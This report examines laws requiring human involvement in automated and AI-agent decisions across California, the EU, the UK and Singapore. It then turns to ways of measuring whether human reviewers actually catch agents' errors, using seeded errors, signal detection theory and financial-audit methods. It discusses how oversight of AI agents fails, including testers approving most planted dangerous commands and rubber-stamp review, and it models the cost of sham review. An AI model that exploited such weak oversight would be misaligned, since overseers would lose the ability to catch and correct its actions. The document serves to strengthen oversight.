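Human review can change what the law requires of a company. Data protection rules in California, the United Kingdom and the European Union give people extra rights when a computer makes an important decision about them, but those rights mostly don't apply if a person took a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems. Singapore has no binding test but has published voluntary advice specific to AI agents.

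### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

That part applies when a business uses technology to make a "significant decision" about someone without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three requirements:

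- The reviewer understands how to read the technology's output and use it in the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

These cover knowledge and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but not the reviewer's attention or motives.

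A business that fails the test must tell people in advance how the technology works, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. Under the regulations, these explanations may include, for example, the role of anyone who takes part in the decision without meeting the test. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet similar requirements and consider whatever the person appealing submits.

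The agency's 2024 draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. In 2025 the agency narrowed the rule to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which it regarded as the riskier use.

Some commenters wanted the narrower text to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time to it. Businesses complained that no reviewer could examine everything "relevant", and the agency answered that reviewers need not look at "all" information. One commenter feared that the rule would cover AI agents doing routine work, and the agency replied that it covers agents if they make significant decisions without human involvement.

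### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. The article doesn't define how much human involvement makes a decision no longer "solely" automated, so courts have had to decide.

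In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. Uber said that a specialist team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nothing showed that they had spoken to the drivers. The decision depended on what Uber could prove, so a company that relies on human review needs evidence of what its reviewers do, as well as a record that they approved.

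The SCHUFA judgment, given by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bank might not be able to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

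According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Similarly, if a shop's clerks accept nearly every fraud rating an agent produces, someone could argue that the rating is the real decision. A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't prove this, since the clerks may have checked the agent's work and found it accurate. The court that ruled on the case also gave no figure for how heavily a decision must rely on the score.

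The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to Article 22. They were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in 2026.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test has applied since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

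The Act also allows companies to automate significant decisions in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Companies that do so must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft requires reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. It also requires them to act before the company applies the decision to the person, and occasional spot checks are not enough. Burges Salmon, another law firm, adds that reviewers need the power to change the decision.

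The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention by when they happen, and companies can easily confuse the two. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, another part of the draft, explains that human involvement takes place while the company is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply at all. Human intervention comes afterwards, as a safeguard for someone who objects to an automated decision. A shop that automatically refuses a customer and then offers an appeal to a manager has provided the safeguard, but the original refusal still counts as solely automated.

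A company must also correctly identify the decision that a person is meant to be involved in. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a company that gets this wrong may misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. In one of its examples, a hospital's system sorts incoming patients by urgency. By the ICO's reasoning, a doctor who examines each patient later is not involved in that decision, because the system has already determined who waits.

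The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO intends to withdraw its previous guidance once the new version is final, so companies that rely on the guidance should check which version is current.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

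The provider has to enable these people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

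The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. A provider could put a warning in the manual and a stop button on the screen, and reviewers could still miss most of the system's errors. A regulator could object to such a design because Article 14 requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces, it also requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

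None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. The trade association Leaseurope reports that systems embedded in products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028.

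### Singapore

Companies don't have to follow Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the law firm CMS describes as a best-practice guide. Singapore first published the framework in January 2026, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) last updated the current version, 1.5, on 5 June.

The IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do. It recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes actions, irreversible actions (including making payments and sending messages) and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

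Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer may need to edit the agent's proposal if the plan is complicated. For a high-risk action, the company can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects it.

The framework also recommends regularly auditing whether oversight still works. The company would track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The IMDA says only that few overrides or fast responses "may" indicate a problem.

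One of the framework's case studies describes Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy. It can read files without approval, while approval to edit them lasts for one session. A user can approve a shell command permanently, but CodeBuddy prompts for approval again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language.

### A refusal approved in ten seconds

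Suppose a customer asks the online shop to refund 600 euros because a chandelier arrived broken. The agent compares the claim with the customer's past orders and refunds, rates it as probable fraud and proposes refusing it. The clerk sees the rating and a one-line summary, and approves the refusal after ten seconds. The shop then emails the refusal to the customer.

| Rule | Does it cover this refusal? | Would the clerk's review be good enough? |
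| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Probably not | No, because the clerk analysed nothing beyond the agent's output |
| EU GDPR | Only if the effect on the customer is significant enough | Probably not, unless the shop can show that the clerk's part was more than symbolic |
| United Kingdom | Only if the effect is significant enough | Probably not, though the clerk did act before the refusal took effect |
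| EU AI Act | No | Depends on the system's design and the clerk's training and authority, not on this approval alone |
| Singapore | Yes, as voluntary advice | The shop has a checkpoint, but an audit should examine such fast approvals |

California's list of significant decisions covers financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An earlier version also included insurance and "essential goods and services", but the agency removed them. A shop that gives a refund is probably not providing a financial service, but it would be if it offered an instalment plan. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, losing 600 euros might be significant for a customer in financial difficulty but not for most others. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not handling refunds.

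So only the voluntary framework clearly covers the refund queue, and a shop could meet all its legal duties on automated decisions even if its clerks read nothing in the queue. The binding tests matter more to a company whose agents screen job applicants or decide on loans.

None of the rules sets a minimum time for review. If the customer's photograph showed a chandelier the shop had never sold, a clerk who knew the shop's products might properly refuse the claim in ten seconds. Judging a fraud rating takes longer, because the clerk must check the history behind it and consider innocent explanations, such as a badly packed delivery. The approval log that AWS recommends would not show whether the clerk had done this.

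### Why a nominal reviewer can pay

If a rule exempts decisions with enough human involvement, a company can save money by adding a reviewer. The law firm Ogletree Deakins tells employers that with sufficient human involvement they can avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities". It isn't recommending sham review, since it also explains that reviewers must have training and actively analyse the output. However, sham review costs less than real review, and a company that isn't caught avoids the same duties.

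Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and would have to spend 40,000 dollars on notices, opt-outs and explanations if the rule applied. Reviewers cost 30 dollars an hour, so five minutes of real review per decision costs 25,000 dollars a year, while a ten-second sham review costs about 830. If the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the sham and the penalty is 200,000 dollars, the expected penalty is 10,000 dollars. The sham then costs about 10,800 dollars, less than half the cost of real review. Real review is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 12 per cent, leaving aside the value of the errors it catches.

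Several commenters on California's rule objected that companies could escape it with minimal human involvement, as they said employers had done under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They also cited research showing that people over-rely on automated systems. The agency replied that the rule sets a performance-based standard and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because a business that wrongly treated itself as exempt would be breaking the law.

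That is right about the legal standard, but a company that wrongly decides the rule doesn't apply won't send the notices that might alert its customers, so somebody else has to discover the mistake. The agency can investigate, and it requires risk assessments for some automated processing of workers and job applicants even when a person makes the decision. In the UK, the ICO has found hiring managers "rubber-stamping" low automated scores at companies that claimed meaningful human involvement.

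The incentive to use a sham reviewer is weaker where the law already lets companies automate. Under the new UK rules, a sham reviewer mainly saves a company the cost of the safeguards, whereas under the GDPR it may also make an otherwise prohibited decision appear lawful. Under the AI Act, a system that scores people's creditworthiness remains high-risk even if a person signs off every result, so the provider and deployer can't use a reviewer to avoid the Act's requirements. They may still be tempted to meet the oversight requirement as cheaply as possible.

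### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that tighter wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

The argument has two steps. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, since they tend to accept bad advice from algorithms and sometimes override good advice. Giving them explanations or more discretion has not reliably fixed this. Second, relying on such oversight also does harm. It reassures the public that somebody will catch the errors, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to justify. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can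 blame the official who was supposed to stop it.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, if a welfare agency wanted an AI agent to propose which claims to reject, it might have to test whether caseworkers catch the agent's wrong rejections. If they didn't, the agency would have to find a better system, protect claimants in a different way, or leave the decisions to people.

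A defender of oversight rules could reply that existing human decisions are often poor too. If an agency has to prove that its new system works but never has to examine the old one, the public may be left with the worse of the two. This is a good reason to compare the two, but not to assume that a reviewer will correct the new system's errors. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings that involved a human reviewer were still wrong.

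A test before adoption could make oversight look better than it will be. Caseworkers in a trial are fresh and know that someone is watching, but a year later they may be bored and see far fewer errors. The agency would have to repeat the test after adoption, which adds to the cost.

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues include giving people reasons and treating them with dignity among a reviewer's possible roles, and a claimant may reasonably want a human to hear an appeal even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Green's argument is weaker against a reviewer who serves these purposes, but it still applies if the agency cites the same reviewer as protection against a faulty algorithm.

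It is risky to rely on a stricter definition of human involvement to exclude token review, though California's agency would presumably answer that its definition already does so. The Claude Code testers could see each command and had the authority to refuse it, yet they approved 86 per cent of the dangerous ones. Training and careful analysis, which California requires, might have improved the result, but only a test could show by how much.

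Green wrote about government, and a private company has no public vote to seek before it adopts an agent. A legislature could still apply Green's demand for evidence to companies by letting them rely on human involvement only if they had measured how often their reviewers catch the system's errors. No binding rule in California, the UK or the EU sets this condition. Singapore's recommended audits come closest, but they measure override rates and response times rather than how often reviewers catch errors.

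## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Override rates are easy to collect because a company's software already records every approval and refusal. But a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30, for an override rate of 3 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 actions at random has the same rate, but on average catches only about one bad action and refuses about 29 good ones.

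To tell these reviewers apart, we need both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions that a reviewer refuses. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of zero, while the random one averages 3 per cent on both. Anyone who refuses actions without looking will have roughly equal rates. Someone who refuses half the queue at random will catch about half the errors but also refuse about half the good actions, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

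### Trading false alarms for catches

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can catch more errors by also flagging more correct work. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for prohibited items. Each image gives the screener some amount of evidence that the bag contains a prohibited item. Bags that contain one produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. The screener sets a threshold and stops every bag whose evidence exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited items but also stops more harmless bags.

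A refund clerk's suspicion works in the same way. The standard measure of how well someone can tell good cases from bad ones, wherever they set the threshold, is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50 per cent, 1.645 for 95 per cent, −1.645 for 5 per cent). A clerk who catches 70 per cent of bad refunds with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a d′ of 0.524 + 1.645 = 2.17. If that ability stays the same and only the threshold moves, the results for 1,000 refunds, 30 of them bad, are:

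| Suspicion needed to refuse | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Bad refunds stopped | Good refunds refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 1% | 44% | 13 | 10 |
| Some | 5% | 70% | 21 | 49 |
| A little | 20% | 91% | 27 | 194 |

Even in the middle row, more than two thirds of the refusals are mistakes, because good refunds are much more common than bad ones.

The formula doesn't fit every task. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 screeners to stop bags more readily, d′ fell, although nothing suggested that the screeners had become worse at the job. A related measure gives the false-alarm rate less weight:

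dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)].

With s = 0.6, it stayed constant. A second experiment, with 124 screeners, gave s = 0.5. The value may be this low because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others, and the same is probably true of bad refunds. With s = 0.5, the clerk who refuses on a little suspicion would catch 82 per cent of the bad refunds instead of 91. A company that reports only d′ could therefore mistake a change in threshold for a change in ability, so it should report the two rates.

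The threshold for reporting an error matters a lot when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high. If refund clerks behave similarly, training in recognising forged receipts may do little for clerks who already recognise forgeries but want more proof before refusing a refund.

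### How to seed errors

A company can measure the catch rate by planting a known number of errors and counting how many reviewers catch. Ordinary work doesn't reveal the rate, because nobody knows how many bad actions everyone missed. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was a large test that used planted errors.

The first step is to choose realistic faults. The shop can start from wrong refunds found in its accounts and change the names and amounts. Some faults should be harder to spot than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error, and keeps a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms.

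Some of the errors planted to test reviewers should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The other seven were all deletions of information. A clerk might similarly notice a wrong price but not a missing photograph.

People who know the work should then check that each planted error is a fair test. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers chose the sounder of an original experiment design and an altered one before learning what the flaw was. They then judged whether the flaw was valid, ambiguous or invalid. The shop could do the same with two experienced clerks. If they disagree about whether a refund is wrong, as people often do about risk, a third clerk who approves it hasn't clearly missed an error.

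The seed must also do no harm if the reviewer approves it. The shop can mark a seeded refund in its payment system so that no money leaves and no email goes out, whatever the clerk decides. It should test that block first. It also has to keep seeds out of its accounts and any data it uses to adjust the agent's rules.

Seeded errors must also stay rare, because people find more errors when errors are common. In the shop's queue, 20 of 1,000 weekly refunds are wrong. Adding ten seeds a week would raise the share of bad refunds from 2 to about 3 per cent. Adding sixty would raise it to about 7.5 per cent, and the clerks might then catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work. The shop could keep the seeds in permanently to retain that improvement, but it can't assume the clerks would catch errors at the measured rate without them.

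The system records the clerk's decision, the reason for it, the time taken and the records the clerk opened. The shop should decide in advance what counts as a catch. Refusing the refund, correcting the amount or escalating the case for the right reason would count, but refusing it because of a misspelt street name would not. To find the false-alarm rate, somebody can check the refusals of real refunds, which are few. *To Err Is Human* (2025) takes the same two-part approach to testing an AI system that checks scientific papers. It uses 90 planted mistakes to measure how many the system catches, and people to judge whether the problems it flags are real.

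Finally, the reviewer should learn that a case was a seed right after deciding on it, before a clerk who has spotted a "fraud" calls the customer or the police. The feedback may also help the clerk improve. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two targets, one of which made up only a fifth of the seeds. Only those who received feedback on the seeds got better at finding that target, though the difference between the groups was not statistically clear.

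Feedback on every case may do the opposite. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing here" in studies where people learned after each item whether they had been right. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The shop should therefore tell clerks about seeds and real mistakes, but not about each correct approval.

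### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long experience with seeded errors. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), screeners then learn from a message whether they found the planted image, missed it, or raised an alarm about a bag with no planted image.

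The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote an early plan to test TIP on checked baggage. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, was not using TIP and had little information on how well its screeners detected threats, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*. By 2009 the TSA's page *Threat Image Projection* described daily tests. Many countries now require TIP. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

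Threat image projection (TIP) may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats, and found the work more engaging, than screeners at airports that had not. They add that TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

Threat image projection (TIP) scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because many of the test images look unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate the realism of 600 TIP images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse where anyone would see it.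 The share was 65 per cent when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it appeared inside a bag.

Screeners at that airport found 88 per cent of TIP images. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the rate for real threats to be lower, because unrealistic images are generally easier to detect. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on TIP also tend to do well in a separate certification test. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. This gap is a reason not to treat 88 per cent as the catch rate for real weapons, though it doesn't measure how much TIP overstates detection, because the two figures come from different tests.

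A seeding programme also needs upkeep. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the TSA could replace images that nearly everyone found and check whether those that many people missed were unfairly hard. But nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 financial year. The TSA said this was because some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, which forced it to switch TIP off, and some older machines could not upload results automatically.

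### Recent trials with AI output

Researchers have begun to test people in a similar way on AI output. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, Dissanayake and colleagues planted hidden defects in code, and Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in an AI system's plans and drafts. Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how well people think they are checking), behavioural oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether they deal with the defect), the only one of the three that gives a catch rate.

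All three studies used tasks set up for research rather than placing seeds in people's ordinary work for months, as airports do, so they can't show whether catch rates change once the job becomes routine. Laboratory results may not carry over to real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four that looked for it in real work. In one of these, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic for 16 radar operators and found no decline.

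### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose the shop's clerks catch 42 of 60 seeded errors. Their measured catch rate is 70 per cent, but with different seeds or on a different day they might have caught 38 or 46. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 60, it runs from about 57 to 80 per cent. The Claude Code study, with 1,053 commands, has an interval of about 12 to 16 per cent around its catch rate of 13.6. The formula treats each seed as an independent trial. If a few clerks judge all 60, the true uncertainty is larger, because one careless clerk affects many results.

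Detecting a fall takes more seeds, since both the earlier and the later rate are uncertain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the shop needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

seeds in each of the two periods.

| Fall in catch rate | Seeds needed in each period | Length of each period at ten seeds a week |
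| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% to 40% | about 40 | 4 weeks |
| 70% to 50% | about 90 | 9 weeks |
| 70% to 60% | about 350 | 35 weeks |

The shop could therefore notice a collapse within a month or so, but it could miss a slow decline for most of a year. A larger company can pool results from many reviewers, though the average may hide one team that has stopped reading.

Scores for individuals are much less reliable. If five clerks share 60 seeds, each sees 12. A clerk who catches 70 per cent in the long run has a 12 per cent chance of catching six or fewer. Even if all five clerks are that good, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will score 50 per cent or less.

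If the seeds are easier to catch than real errors, the measured catch rate will be too high, however many seeds the shop uses. Suppose 40 of the 60 seeds were easy and the clerks caught 38 of them, while the other 20 were hard and they caught 4. The total is still 42, or 70 per cent. But if four fifths of real errors are hard to catch, the expected catch rate for real errors is only 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35 per cent. The shop should report easy and hard seeds separately and weight them by how common each kind of error is. It can only estimate those weights, because it knows only about the errors somebody found. With just 20 hard seeds, the catch rate for them is also very uncertain, with an interval of about 8 to 42 per cent.

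### Other ways to check the reviewer

A blind second review uses real errors instead of planted ones. A second clerk judges a random sample of cases without seeing the first clerk's decisions. If the second clerk finds 15 bad refunds and the first clerk stopped 10 of them, the first clerk's catch rate is about 67 per cent. This assumes the clerks make independent mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Errors that both clerks miss are left out of the calculation, so shared mistakes make the estimate too high. The method also needs a large sample, because 100 refunds would contain only about two bad ones.

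Time per case can reveal reviews that were too fast to be a proper check, as the figures from Cigna suggest. The company should compare the time spent on each case with the time that case requires. Even then, the measure can mislead, because a clerk may leave a case open while doing something else. A log of which records the clerk opened is more informative.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) supports this, though its reviewer was an AI model checking financial drafts seeded with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed it, so its misses came from not looking up such a line. People are less consistent, and some of the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues misread evidence they had in front of them.

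Requests for more evidence suggest that a reviewer has noticed a gap. But a clerk who wants to put off decisions can ask every customer for another photograph, and a better approval screen should reduce requests even if the clerks are as careful as before. An unusually high or low number is a reason to read some of the cases before drawing conclusions about the reviewers.

The refusal rate can also mislead. A careful clerk will refuse less often if the agent improves, and a careless clerk may refuse more often if the agent gets worse, yet still miss most of the errors. Checking whether each refusal was justified shows how many were mistaken, but not how many errors the clerk missed.

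Harms discovered after review are the most direct evidence that it failed, but this evidence arrives late and includes only errors that someone noticed and reported. A customer who receives 100 euros too much may keep quiet, though one who receives too little will complain. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 114 of 152 reported incidents with less autonomous systems, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. In one case, an academic outside the firm identified the errors after publication.

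Even a detailed error log leaves out errors that everyone missed, so it can't show what share of all errors a reviewer caught. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who found each mistake in three experiments run by a person with a team of agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the logged errors introduced by one group of agents. The agents may also have corrected some errors before the person had a chance to see them, so these shares are not strict catch rates.

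### Objections to testing reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues' warning about workplace surveillance also applies to seeding. Seeding records less than a camera or keystroke log, though, and the shop can show each clerk their own results while managers see only the team's. The tests can also protect clerks, because managers will find it harder to blame one clerk for approving a kind of error that nobody catches. These protections depend on the shop keeping its promise about who sees the scores, so it should agree the rules with staff before the first test.

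Testing can also cause stress. According to GAO, TSA officials acted on complaints that parts of an annual skills test caused needless anxiety and affected performance. They split the test into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on the practical sections. Pass rates rose, possibly in part because the test had become easier.

The shop can also answer the complaint that seeds deceive reviewers by telling its clerks that seeds exist, how often they appear and what happens to the results, and concealing only which cases they are. The experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* did this with simulated scans, because the researchers thought professional radiologists would be impossible to deceive. Added targets raised the share of scans containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the second experiment, participants still found more of the real targets than pairs who checked each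 image twice, but they also raised more false alarms. Announcing the seeds therefore needn't make them useless, though people who know about them may check more carefully than they otherwise would. If the shop never stops using seeds, that extra care becomes part of the clerks' ordinary work.

Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. Some airport screeners say they recognise TIP images because they look artificial, and someone who searches for signs of a fake may overlook a real weapon. The TSA had a similar problem when it tested screeners by having people covertly carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when a contractor repeated the tests than when local staff ran them, and officials suspected that screeners had known about the local tests. In a refund queue, clerks could recognise a seed because the customer has no order history. The shop can copy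 the details of real cases, vary the timing and occasionally ask clerks which cases they thought were seeds. If they guess well, the catch rate overstates how well they catch real errors.

The most serious objection is that targets can distort the results. A clerk who must catch 90 per cent of seeds can get there by refusing on the slightest suspicion. In the earlier example, that raised the catch rate from 70 to 91 per cent but quadrupled the number of customers wrongly refused. Tracking false alarms as well makes this visible, but clerks will still be tempted to take special care with likely seeds. The shop should therefore use low scores to look for problems with the queue, the screen or the training, not to set anyone's pay. Managers who answer for the team's catch rate and also choose the seeds can meet the target by choosing easy ones.

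## Auditing a review step

A low catch rate shows that clerks are missing bad refunds, but not why. They may never see the record that would expose the error, or they may have it on the screen and not read it. Financial auditors have a method for telling these problems apart, because companies rely on managers' reviews to catch mistakes in their accounts. For example, a finance chief may compare each branch's expenses with its forecast every month and look into any large difference. Auditors call this a management review control.

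The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US, sets out the method in its standard *AS 2201*. The auditor first tests the review's design by checking whether it could catch the error if a competent person with enough authority followed the company's procedure. The auditor then tests its operation by checking whether such a person actually followed it. The clerk can't make up for a failed design by trying harder. If only the operation fails, a new screen may not help much, and the shop should look at the clerk's workload and incentives.

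### Why a signature is weak evidence

In a 2013 practice alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, the PCAOB's staff told auditors that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. A clerk's signature looks the same whether the clerk studied the photograph or never opened it.

PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by eight firms and found that in 46 of them (15 per cent) the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the client's internal controls. Inspectors frequently cited poor testing of management reviews as one of the faults.

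The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they normally provide. From least to most, they are asking people what they do, watching them do it, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking is never enough by itself. In the refund queue, a clerk will probably say that they look at every photograph, and will probably do so while an auditor is watching. A log can show that the clerk opened a photograph, but to find out whether the clerk judged it correctly, the auditor has to judge the same photograph.

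An absence of known errors doesn't show that a review step works either. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors conclude that a control works just because they found no mistakes in the accounts, since there may have been nothing for the control to catch.

### Testing the design

The auditor first writes down the errors that the review step must catch, in enough detail to show how each could happen. "Wrong refunds" is too vague. PCAOB staff point out that a financial auditor who names overstated revenue as a risk without working out how it could happen has no basis for choosing which controls to test.

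Next, the auditor traces one case from request to outcome, which financial auditors call a walkthrough. The auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff and questions people at each important point. In the shop, the auditor would follow a refund from the customer's message through the agent's proposal, the routing rule and the clerk's decision to the payment. To cover types of case that the chosen refund doesn't include, the auditor might also ask the clerk what happens when a photograph is missing or two records disagree.

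Suppose the trace shows that the clerk sees the customer's message, the photograph and the current order, but no earlier refunds. The auditor can then go through the list of errors:

| Error the step must catch | Could a careful clerk catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| The refund exceeds the price of the damaged item | Yes, because the order shows the prices |
| The customer has already had a refund for this item | No, because the screen leaves out earlier refunds |
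| Six claims share a delivery address | No, because the clerk sees one claim at a time |
| The photograph shows a product the shop never sold | Only if the clerk knows the shop's products |

The two failures need a new screen or an automatic check, and the auditor can report them without examining a single past decision.

A review can also be too coarse to catch an error. If a manager looks only at the weekly total for 1,000 refunds, one overpayment of 100 euros won't stand out. The PCAOB staff therefore want auditors to consider how much detail a reviewer sees and how large a difference has to be before the reviewer investigates it.

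The auditor then checks four things about the reviewer's position.

**Information.** If a reviewer relies on a computer-generated report, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test both the review and the controls over the report. In the shop, the auditor would confirm that the prices on the clerk's screen come from the order database. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for financial reporting. If a manager approves an AI system's match between an accounting entry and its supporting documents using only the system's output, the manager is relying on the AI. The company then needs evidence about the AI itself, including its version and settings. It may need less of this evidence if the manager repeats the match from the documents.

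The auditor can test the reviewer's authority by using the controls on a test case to refuse a refund, change its amount, and pause the agent. Each instruction should take effect before any money leaves.

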